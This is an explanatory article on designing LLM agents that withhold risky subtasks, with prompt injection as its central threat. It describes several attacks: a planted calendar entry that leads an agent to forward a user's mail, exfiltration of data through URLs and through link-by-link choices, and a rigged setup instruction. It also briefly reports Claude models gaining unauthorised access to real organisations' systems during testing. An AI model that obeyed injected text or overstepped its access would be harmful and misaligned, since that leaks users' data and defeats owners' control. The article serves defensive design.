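# Least capability design: which subtasks to withhold from a language model

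## Why an agent that reads and acts is hard to trust

Least capability design is a way of building software around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The designer gives the model only the subtasks, tools and choices that a job needs, and has ordinary code or people do the rest. It extends least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should be able to read and change only what its work requires.

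Least capability design matters mainly for agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill. An agent with access to someone's mail and calendar can save them a lot of work, but the same access lets it leak the mail, and nobody has yet found a way to train a model never to do so.

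### How an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a calendar or send a message. Ordinary software around the model, called the orchestrator, does these things for it. The developer gives the model a written description of each available tool and the inputs it takes. When the model's output names a tool in the agreed format, the orchestrator runs that tool.

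Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John". The orchestrator adds this request to the context window, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The window already contains the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the calendar tool and gives today's date. The orchestrator queries the calendar, adds the result to the context window after the request, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model might next output a search for John in the address book, and then a call to the email tool with his address and a summary of the day's meetings. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply with no tool call.

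Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent in effect writes a new program for every request as it runs. This makes agents useful for jobs that no developer foresaw, such as sending a schedule to a boss. It also means that there is no finished program to inspect beforehand, and that any new text in the context window can change what the program does next.

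Now suppose that a stranger wrote one of today's calendar entries, which anyone who knows the user's email address can do by sending an invitation. The entry's description contains an instruction to forward the last month of the user's messages to the stranger before sharing any schedule. The orchestrator copies the description into the context window along with the entries for the dentist and the budget meeting. The model's next output may be the email to John that the user intended, or it may be a search of the mailbox, followed by an email to the stranger.

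This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an attack similar to the calendar one, with the text hidden in an email that the agent summarises. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

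### Instructions and data in one stream of text

This confusion is an old problem in computer security. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and many early websites built these commands by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a template. For example, a command to find a customer might put the visitor's text between two quotation marks, as the customer's name. If the visitor typed a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the customer table, the quotation mark ended the name early, and the database ran the rest as a command. This attack is called SQL injection.

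*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) credits the parameterised query with curing SQL injection, which better detection of malicious input had not done. The website first sends the database a command with a blank in it. The database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank, so the text cannot become a command, whatever it contains. If an attacker types a command into a customer search, the database only looks for a customer with that name.

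Prompt injection has no such cure, because parameterised queries rely on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell commands from values. English has no grammatical mark that separates an order from a report of an order, and developers train language models to follow instructions in English. A developer can put markers around the calendar text and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. But the markers and the warning are more text in the same context window, and the model may ignore them. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither careful prompting nor further training reliably made models separate instructions from data.

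Even if models could spot every instruction in what they read, a second difficulty would remain, because users often want the agent to follow some of them. An agent learns how to operate a tool by reading its documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a software bug report, which finds that the report depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. In the schedule example, a calendar entry might carry a note from John's secretary asking for room numbers in anything sent to him, and most users would be glad if the assistant complied. This note differs from the stranger's in who wrote it and how far it departs from the request, but the wording alone may not reveal either.

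### The confused deputy

The stranger in the example has no password to the user's mailbox and doesn't need one, because the agent already has access and the stranger only has to influence how the agent uses it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write in the folder where a company kept its billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved a file of debugging notes, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the company's bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the system didn't track whose behalf the compiler was acting on.

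An agent is a deputy of this kind, but it has a much wider remit and takes orders much more loosely. An injected instruction that would make a chatbot write a bad paragraph can make an agent forward the user's messages to the stranger. The mail server allows this because the account is authorised to read its own mail and send it on. A stricter password or a more secure mailbox would not prevent it. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection in an agent with tools as a problem of authorisation, whereas earlier defences treated it as a problem of filtering out bad content.

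### An outsider who steers, and a model that strays

Least capability design tries to address two dangers: attacks such as the stranger's calendar entry, and mistakes the model makes without any attacker. The model may pick the wrong John from an address book that holds two. It may attach the whole calendar, medical appointments included, when the user meant only the meetings. It may notice that two appointments clash and cancel one without being asked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed more serious cases, in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

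Distinguishing the two helps because some defences work against only one of them. Software that keeps the stranger's text away from the model doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong John. Removing the mailbox search prevents the leak whether a stranger prompted it or the model misread its job.

### Why training does not settle the matter

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and stay within their job, and this helps a great deal. But it provides what Christodorescu and colleagues call a conditional and statistical guarantee, meaning that the model behaves correctly with some probability, which depends on the input. In ordinary engineering, a component that works 99% of the time may be good enough because faults occur more or less at random. An attacker, however, deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail, and can automate the search.

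Even a model that resists most single attacks can often be compromised when the attacker can retry. In 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, then among the most resistant models, against attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because nearly all attacks fail in some situations and succeed early in others.

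Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to a test of coding agents. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the measurements at one, ten and a hundred attempts come from Gray Swan's benchmark for tool use. The coding test was separate and used a different automated attacker. The model did much better on that test. When it reasoned at length before acting, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases at one attempt and 10.0% at 200.

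Results also vary with the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

The models of late 2026 are far harder to fool than the earlier ones. Anthropic's September card reports the following figures for two of them, both of which reasoned before acting. The Gray Swan benchmark here is newer than the one used to test Opus 4.5, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series. In the other tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, or ten in the browser test.

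| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 10 attempts | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
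| Coding, stronger attacker, with injection detectors | 18.21% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 2.09% of attempts, 7 of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Web browsing, with all safeguards | 0% | 0% |

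The first three rows show real progress. Given fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded against the best model from another developer in 9.2% of cases, and against most of the others in 24% to 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

The coding rows all test Opus 5, but the success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% with a second attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios, and a real attacker seldom knows the target so well or gets 200 tries unnoticed. That seems fair, but the low figure evidently reflected the first attacker's ability as much as the model's resistance.

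Fable 5.1's results in the same test are harder to interpret because a filter for cybersecurity content diverted about 64% of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through the older model, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The newest model may be close to immune to this attacker, or the filter may have diverted the attacks most likely to work. Either way, users are still exposed to the older model's weaknesses, because the filter sends some of their requests to it.

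A perfect score on browser security tests can quickly become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on that model in 129 browser scenarios. In the September tests, attacks that testers had developed against an earlier model succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 scenarios with the safeguards off, and in none with them on. The same article reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's general benchmark. By September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports, the rate was 4.8%.

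Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can reach many targets. If Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate for a single attempt carried over to ordinary use, an attacker who sent one email to each of a thousand inboxes could expect about one success. Most attackers would succeed less often because their attacks would be weaker than Gray Swan's. A patient attacker might succeed more often by designing attacks around the specific defence, which is how researchers broke twelve published defences.

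OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues quote this remark to support their view that code outside the model has to keep instructions and data apart, because no training can guarantee that the model will do so. Such code could let the schedule assistant send one email to the address listed for John in the user's contacts, and block every other action the model attempts.

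## Privilege, skill, autonomy and discretion: what is being minimised

A designer could make the schedule assistant safer by taking away its access to the mailbox, running it on a weaker model, making it ask before every email, or having ordinary code fill in John's address. These changes limit its privilege, skill, autonomy and discretion respectively, though people tend to describe all of them as limiting what the agent "can do". A system can have very little of one and a great deal of another.

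### Four things a designer can limit

Privilege is what a program may read or change. The schedule assistant's privilege covers the calendar, the address book, stored mail and sending new mail, because the user's account gives access to all four. The assistant has this privilege even if the model never uses it.

Skill is how well a model does things when nothing stops it. A more skilful model picks the right John more often, but it would also write a more convincing fraudulent email if an attacker steered it. A model has the same skill wherever a developer installs it, while its privilege depends on the installation. A tightly confined system can run the best model available, so least capability design does not require a less skilful model, though the name may suggest it.

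Autonomy is how long a model acts without a person. An assistant that stops for approval before each email has little autonomy, and one that works through the inbox overnight has a lot.

Discretion is the range of consequential choices determined by the model's output rather than by code or a person. In the schedule task, the model's output might determine the recipient, the day, the wording and whether to attach anything. If code takes the address from the user's contacts and the date from the system clock, and never attaches a file, the model's output determines only the wording. The system's privilege is unchanged, since it still reads the calendar and sends mail. The definition is limited to consequential choices because every word a model produces is a choice, and most of those choices affect nobody.

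Autonomy and discretion are easy to confuse. Stopping to ask a person reduces a model's autonomy, but it reduces the model's discretion only if the person really chooses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a user who approves everything out of habit leaves the choices with the model. Conversely, a model that sorts incoming mail into five folders could run for a year without a person involved and decide only which folder each message goes into.

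### A rent payer and a research assistant

Suppose a landlord emails a tenant each month when the rent is due. A model reads the email and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it asks for the rent. If the output is "yes", ordinary code pays £1,200 to the landlord's account, at most once a month. The payment tool is dangerous because it moves money, but the model can only use it to trigger this fixed payment. An attacker who took complete control of the model's output could, at worst, cause the rent to be paid at the wrong time or missed.

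Suppose a research assistant has ten tools, which search the user's notes and mail, open web pages, convert units and so on. None of them can pay, delete or send anything, and an auditor who looked at them one at a time would probably pass them all. But a web address can carry text. An injected instruction could make the model find a confidential email and then open a page on the attacker's site, with the email's contents added to the end of the address. The attacker's server records every address requested from it, so the attacker now has the email. Ten tools used over six steps allow a million different sequences of calls, without counting the different inputs to each call, and nobody will have reviewed more than a few of them.

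The rent payer has the more dangerous privilege, and the research assistant has far more discretion. A measure that grades tools one at a time can rank the two systems the wrong way round. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, grade each tool by whether its effects are reversible, are visible to outsiders or involve a transfer of value. Every tool the model can see then adds 0, 1 or 4 points to a score they call the weighted attack surface. The rent payer would score 4. The research assistant would score 0 if whoever graded its tools made the easy mistake of treating opening a web page as merely reading. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that grading tools individually misses those that are dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, tries to address this problem for groups of agents.

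Someone might object that the rent payer has little privilege either, if one describes its permission precisely enough: it may pay one landlord one sum once a month. This is a fair point, and some recent writing on agents does define privilege this finely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would apply least privilege at five levels:

- which tools the model can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
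- what goes into the call, such as the recipient or the amount
- how much data comes back to the model
- how much authority a second agent receives when the first hands it a subtask

When permissions specify recipients and amounts, limiting privilege comes close to limiting discretion, but a permission can still leave room for judgement. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and emails the summary and the affected data to an outsider. Every call is within the agent's permissions. The flaw is that the model's output determines which records count as old, when code could do this by comparing dates.

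### Tickets, privileges and weak languages

The idea of giving a program only what it needs is about as old as shared computers. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed giving each running program a list of "capabilities", each of which pointed to one object, such as a section of memory, and specified what the program could do with it. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. A capability in this sense limits privilege and has nothing to do with skill.

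Tickets can also prevent the confused deputy problem. If Norm Hardy's compiler had required the user to supply a ticket for the output file, the company's billing file would have been safe, because the user had no ticket for it.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave least privilege its standard form, as one of eight design principles. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

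In one of their examples, an airline booking agent can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the full list of passengers on a flight. The airline might withhold the list from the booking agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The rule limits privilege in order to control who makes the decision. Least capability design applies the same reasoning to a model.

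The closest precedent for limiting discretion comes from the design of the web. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) recommends using "the least powerful language suitable" for publishing information or programs on the web. It was written for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards. A language's power here means the range of things it can express. General programming languages are the most powerful because they can express any computation, but one usually can't tell what a program written in one will do without running it.

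Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn give the example of a weather report. If a website publishes the figures as plain structured data, other software can tabulate, average or plot them. If it instead publishes a program that draws a weather display, a search engine can't tell that the program is about the weather. They care mostly about this kind of reuse and give security only a short paragraph, where they observe that weaker languages are usually easier to secure.

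The security point carries over well to language models. A model that writes a script for the orchestrator to run can express almost anything, and the script is hard to check. If the model must instead answer "yes" or "no", a developer can work out the consequences of both answers beforehand. Restricting the output in this way limits the model's discretion but not its privilege, since a "yes" can still move £1,200. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also warn that people forced to use too weak a language end up with clumsy and confusing workarounds.

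### The versions written for agents

The best-known guidance for developers comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces harmful actions by systems built on language models to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list, up from sixth in 2025.

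OWASP illustrates the three causes with an assistant that summarises incoming mail using a plugin that can both read and send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could cut privilege by switching to a plugin that only reads mail, or by logging in to the mail service with read-only access. The read-only login is the stronger of the two because the mail service will block sending even if the plugin has a fault. The developer could cut autonomy by requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

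OWASP doesn't list discretion among the causes, but some of its advice limits discretion. It tells developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer. If the job is to save a file, a tool that only writes files is enough, and it gives the model far fewer ways to go wrong.

In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a separate list for agents, which introduced a principle of "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Taken literally, this limits autonomy. The word "bounded" suggests a limit on discretion too, but the definition doesn't specify what should set the bounds.

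The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, lists least privilege first among ten principles. An agent's capabilities should be "scoped to the minimum necessary for its current task and context", and the scope should change as the task does. "Capabilities" here means permissions and tools, so the principle limits privilege. It adds to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 version the requirement that permissions shrink and grow while the agent works. Saltzer and Schroeder had already called such changes a severe complication for any protection system.

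### Why least privilege fits language models badly

Least privilege assumes that someone can list what a job needs before it starts. This is reasonable for a phone app. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, an Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a menu, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. A language model can stand in for any program, so it might book a flight and then correct a spreadsheet. There is no fixed code to check, and whoever installed the model didn't know that either task was coming. It is easier to grant every permission that might be useful, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that developers are tempted to do so.

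The alternative is to work out the permissions afresh for each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The issue is a page on GitLab, a website where programmers manage their projects, and the agent needs only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent must read the page but no longer needs to write on it. The orchestrator could clear the context window and work out new permissions from the new request alone, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned so far. If it keeps the context, the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written, can influence the new permissions.

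Something also has to translate the request into permissions. If a model does this, the permissions are among the choices its output determines. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the wording of a task, and cautions that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more than the user intended. Permissions are also harder to limit for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because permission to click is close to permission to do anything.

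Even if someone solved all of this, the least set of privileges a task needs would often be enough for an attack. An assistant that answers mail has to read and send it, and a program that can do both can forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Iyer and Suresh Babu's defence also has this limit. It hides each risky tool until the task needs it and there is trusted evidence that the user has authorised its use, but they state that it does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation, or an authorised email from going to the wrong recipient.

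At that point the designer can still reduce discretion. Code can address each reply to the sender of the original message and give the model only that message. The system as a whole still has the same access to the mail account, but a stranger can no longer use an email to control who receives a message or to extract information from the rest of the inbox.

### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician and programmer who wrote the mail server qmail, rejected least privilege in a 2007 paper, *Some Thoughts on Security After Ten Years of qmail 1.0*. He argued that cutting a program's privileges may reduce the damage from some flaws but almost never removes the flaws. In his view, the important measure is the amount of trusted code, meaning code that could violate the user's security requirements if it were wrong. A program with very few privileges can still violate those requirements.

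A mail summariser with no tools is a good test of the objection. The model reads the morning's messages and summarises them, but it can't send, delete or look up anything. It is close to ideal by the standards of least privilege, yet it can misreport every email. It can leave out the bank's fraud warning, or say the rent is unchanged when the landlord has raised it. An attacker's message could make it report that the bank wants the user to call, and give the attacker's number. Taking away the model's tools doesn't reduce the user's need to trust it to summarise the emails accurately.

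The objection is a particular problem for language models because they are hard to inspect. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles was to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, so that engineers could check them line by line. A large language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can check this way. Christodorescu and colleagues think that building provable defences on top of such a component may be impossible.

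Bernstein seems right that confinement doesn't make a summary accurate. But a user may trust a component for one purpose and not for another. Before the developer removed the tools, the user had to trust the model both to report the mail correctly and to keep it private. Afterwards the user no longer has to trust it for privacy, as long as the software that displays the summary doesn't automatically load images from web addresses in the text, which would let the mail leak again. For privacy, the trusted code has shrunk from an enormous model to a small program that passes text to the screen.

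Discretion is also closer than privilege to what Bernstein wanted to minimise. The summariser has no privilege to act, but it has considerable discretion if the user relies on its summary to decide which messages to open and which bills to pay. A designer who looks for discretion will notice this and can have ordinary code print every message's sender and subject beside the summary, with a link to the original, so that the fraud warning appears on the page whatever the model produces.

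The designer can also run the model separately on each message. Bernstein's paper contains a similar idea for a program that converts pictures between formats. If the program handles one picture at a time and can reach nothing else, a malicious picture can corrupt only its own conversion, and whoever made it could have drawn anything they liked anyway. Similarly, a stranger whose email hijacks its own summary gains little more than they could by writing a dishonest email. When one run summarises the whole inbox, that email can also change what the user reads about the message from the bank.

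None of this corrects an honest mistake about the landlord's new rent. The user still has to open the landlord's message, or the designer has to find a way for code to copy the figure from it.

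## How to decide which subtasks to withhold

To apply least capability design, a designer has to decide which subtasks go to the model, which to ordinary code and which to a person. Engineers faced a similar choice long before language models existed, when they decided how much of an air traffic controller's work to automate.

### Dividing work between people and machines

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. People appeared to be better at improvising, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement, and machines at repetitive work, calculation and fast, precise responses. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list and traces its influence. Many engineers used the list as a method, automating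 whatever a machine does better and leaving the rest to people.

Language models have many of the skills that the Fitts list assigns to humans. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for something like this, writing that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". A designer who followed the list today would give the model more subtasks with each new release, eventually including handling payments and passwords. The list compares how well people and machines perform, but it leaves out how much harm a failure would do and whether a stranger could cause the failure.

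A later framework, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), does take failure into account. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Under this framework, designers judge a design first by its effects on the people who work with it, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Least capability design usually lets the model do much of the gathering and analysing, but little of the choosing and acting. The boundaries are blurry, though, since a misleading mail summary can determine what the user does next.

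As de Winter and Dodou recount, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to dividing work by comparing the strengths of people and computers. They argued that these strengths aren't fixed, because giving one subtask to a machine changes the work that remains. For example, a clerk who reads complaints and pays refunds may notice three suspiciously similar letters, but won't see them if a model reads the letters and the clerk only approves payments. This seems a good reason to examine closely any job left to a person, but the designer still has to divide the work somehow.

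### Five questions about each subtask

Five questions decide most cases. Untrusted content here means any text that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered.

1. Does exact code already do the subtask?
2. Can someone undo the result?
3. Has the model read untrusted content?
4. Can code or a person check the output cheaply?
5. Does the subtask decide who may do what?

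Code can compare two dates, add up a bill or look up John's address exactly. The best models rarely get these wrong either, but code gives the same answer whatever a stranger has written in the calendar, and an auditor can read it. Code is exact only if someone can specify the right answer for every case beforehand. A filter that looks for "tax" in file names, for example, will miss a scanned letter from the tax office and include a taxi receipt. A model can help write code for these subtasks, as long as someone reviews it before it runs.

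Designers can make some results easier to undo. An assistant could save an email as a draft instead of sending it, move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or hold a payment for a day. These measures help only if someone notices the mistake in time. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, points out that even reading sensitive data can have lasting effects, because nobody can reliably undo its disclosure. It recommends identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision.

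A model has read untrusted content if that content is in its context window, so the same model can read a stranger's email in one run and start the next with a clean window. Outputs from the first run are also untrusted, since the stranger may have influenced them. If the window contains untrusted content, the designer should assume that an attacker wrote the output and work out the worst thing that output could do. This assumption is pessimistic for most text. An instruction in a company's own manual is less likely to be an attack than one in a stranger's email, partly because the company could find the employee who wrote it.

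A model can do work that would otherwise be too risky if its output is easy to check. For example, a model might search a rambling complaint for an order number, and code can then confirm that the number belongs to the signed-in customer. A summary is much harder to check, because the checker has to read the original. Human reviewers can also miss content that isn't visible to them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) notes that an attacker could get an email assistant to encode private data in characters that don't appear on the screen. A careful user could read the draft, find nothing wrong and send it. A second model can check the first, but an attacker may be able to fool both.

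If exact code can do the subtask, code should do it. The model should not decide who may do what, even if someone could check or undo its decisions. It can do other subtasks if someone can undo a bad result in time or easily check the result before it takes effect. When neither is possible, the designer can narrow the model's choices until the worst output is tolerable, or give the subtask to a person. In judging how bad an output could be, the designer has to allow for the model's own mistakes and, if the model reads untrusted content, for whatever output an attacker would choose.

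### Why permissions and passwords stay out of the model

Checking identity, granting permission, holding passwords and enforcing policy are the strongest candidates for subtasks a model should never do, because every other safeguard depends on them. A shop may lose the price of a kettle if a model misclassifies one complaint, but if the model accepts a stranger's claim to be the shop's manager, the stranger can approve any number of refunds and raise the refund limit.

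If a model both chooses an action and decides whether the rules permit it, an attacker who controls the model's output controls both decisions, so the permission check gives no protection. OpenAI therefore recommends that untrusted content should never be enough to authorise a consequential action, and that controls should still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. It also recommends keeping passwords and similar credentials out of the context window. The orchestrator can add them to a request after the model has written it, so no attack on the model can extract them from its context.

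Withholding these subtasks rarely makes a system much less useful, because ordinary code has done them for decades. One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. A customer might talk the model into returning somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this without limiting what the chatbot does for honest customers, either by asking for the customer's login details when the model requests a return or by having code restrict each session to one customer's data.

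However, deciding whether an action is permitted sometimes requires judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. If the company already permits payments to this supplier and the sum is within the limit, a fixed list of approved suppliers and amounts would allow the payment. But renewing the subscription means signing a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

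A model could help here if it can only reduce what the rules permit. It might flag the renewal as unusual and send it to a person, but it could not approve a payment that the rules block. Banks already use statistical models this way to stop suspicious card payments. False alarms can delay a company's bills, and an attacker might cause them deliberately, but that is usually better than letting the attacker spend the company's money. OpenAI similarly allows a model to recommend human review of an ambiguous case, but warns against making such advice the only protection. Under this restriction, a model can still draft a policy for a person to approve.

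### Three published rules

The best-known rule for agents, from the programmer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and any means of sending information out. The calendar attack on the schedule assistant needed all three, so removing any one of them would have stopped it. Any web request can carry data, so designers often include the third without noticing.

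Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, meaning one continuous context window:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a job needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the designer has to find another reliable way to validate them. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. Letting it read mail only from trusted senders removes A. Running it in a test environment with no real data removes B. Meta counts C as removed if the assistant can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal company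 files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The model's output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that leaks data when someone clicks it. They propose six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees: action-selector, plan-then-execute, map-reduce, dual LLM, code-then-execute and context-minimization.

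The rules give different answers for some simple systems.

| System | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all incoming mail and can write to anyone | Rules it out | Requires approval | Rule it out |
| Reads web pages and can delete a company's files, but can't send anything out | Does not apply | Requires approval | Rule it out |
| Reads web pages and can post public comments, with no private data or sensitive access | Does not apply | Permits it | Rule it out if a comment could do harm |
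| Summarises all incoming mail and has no tools | Does not apply | Permits it | Permit it if the summary can do no harm |
| Reads only the user's own notes and can pay any bill | Does not apply | Permits it | Permit it |

As the second row shows, the trifecta's main gap is that it covers only data theft. The third row is the subject of a small dispute. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to it. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it means the designer has to recognise every sensitive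 system before counting the properties, and could easily miss one such as a public comment page.

The last system breaks none of the rules, because no stranger can reach it. The model could still misread a note and pay the wrong bill. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. A designer who asks the five questions will find this risk, because a payment is hard to undo and nothing checks it. The rules also apply to a whole agent or session, so they show that a combination is dangerous, but the designer still has to decide which subtask to withhold.

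Willison thinks the easiest ingredient of the lethal trifecta to remove is usually the means of sending data out. He reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules to limit the web requests that could carry data to an attacker, but a malicious web page can still distort the answer the user reads.

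Limits like this are easy to get slightly wrong. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an attacker could not make it send out stolen data by adding the data to an address. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site contained instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time, and Claude's requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. Each choice among 26 links conveys up to 4.7 bits, so a model that can only pick from a list can still send out arbitrary text if it picks often enough.

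Better models and automated checks may make the lethal trifecta less dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of three Claude models in its coding tool's auto mode, in which software screens actions so that the user needn't approve each one. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded, across 72 scenarios designed by an outside firm. One Anthropic employee suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison would like more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals the data, but the instruction looks like ordinary setup, and he doesn't see how any check could catch it. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which is a very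 good result for a model that can do limited damage but a poor basis for giving one the company's passwords.

### A refund agent, divided into subtasks

In this invented example, an online shop wants to automate refunds for kitchen goods. It refunds the full price of damaged items within 30 days, and the delivery fee if a parcel arrives late. A customer signs in and writes that a £35 kettle has arrived with a cracked lid.

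A single agent with access to the complaint, the customer records and the payment system would have all three of Meta's properties. It would also have the lethal trifecta, because it replies to the customer. The shop could instead divide the job as follows.

| Subtask | Who does it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the complaint | Model with no tools, which sees only this customer's order | Code can't reliably interpret free text |
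| Classifying it | Model, which picks one item from the order and one of five categories, including "unclear" | A wrong answer affects one order, and "unclear" goes to a person |
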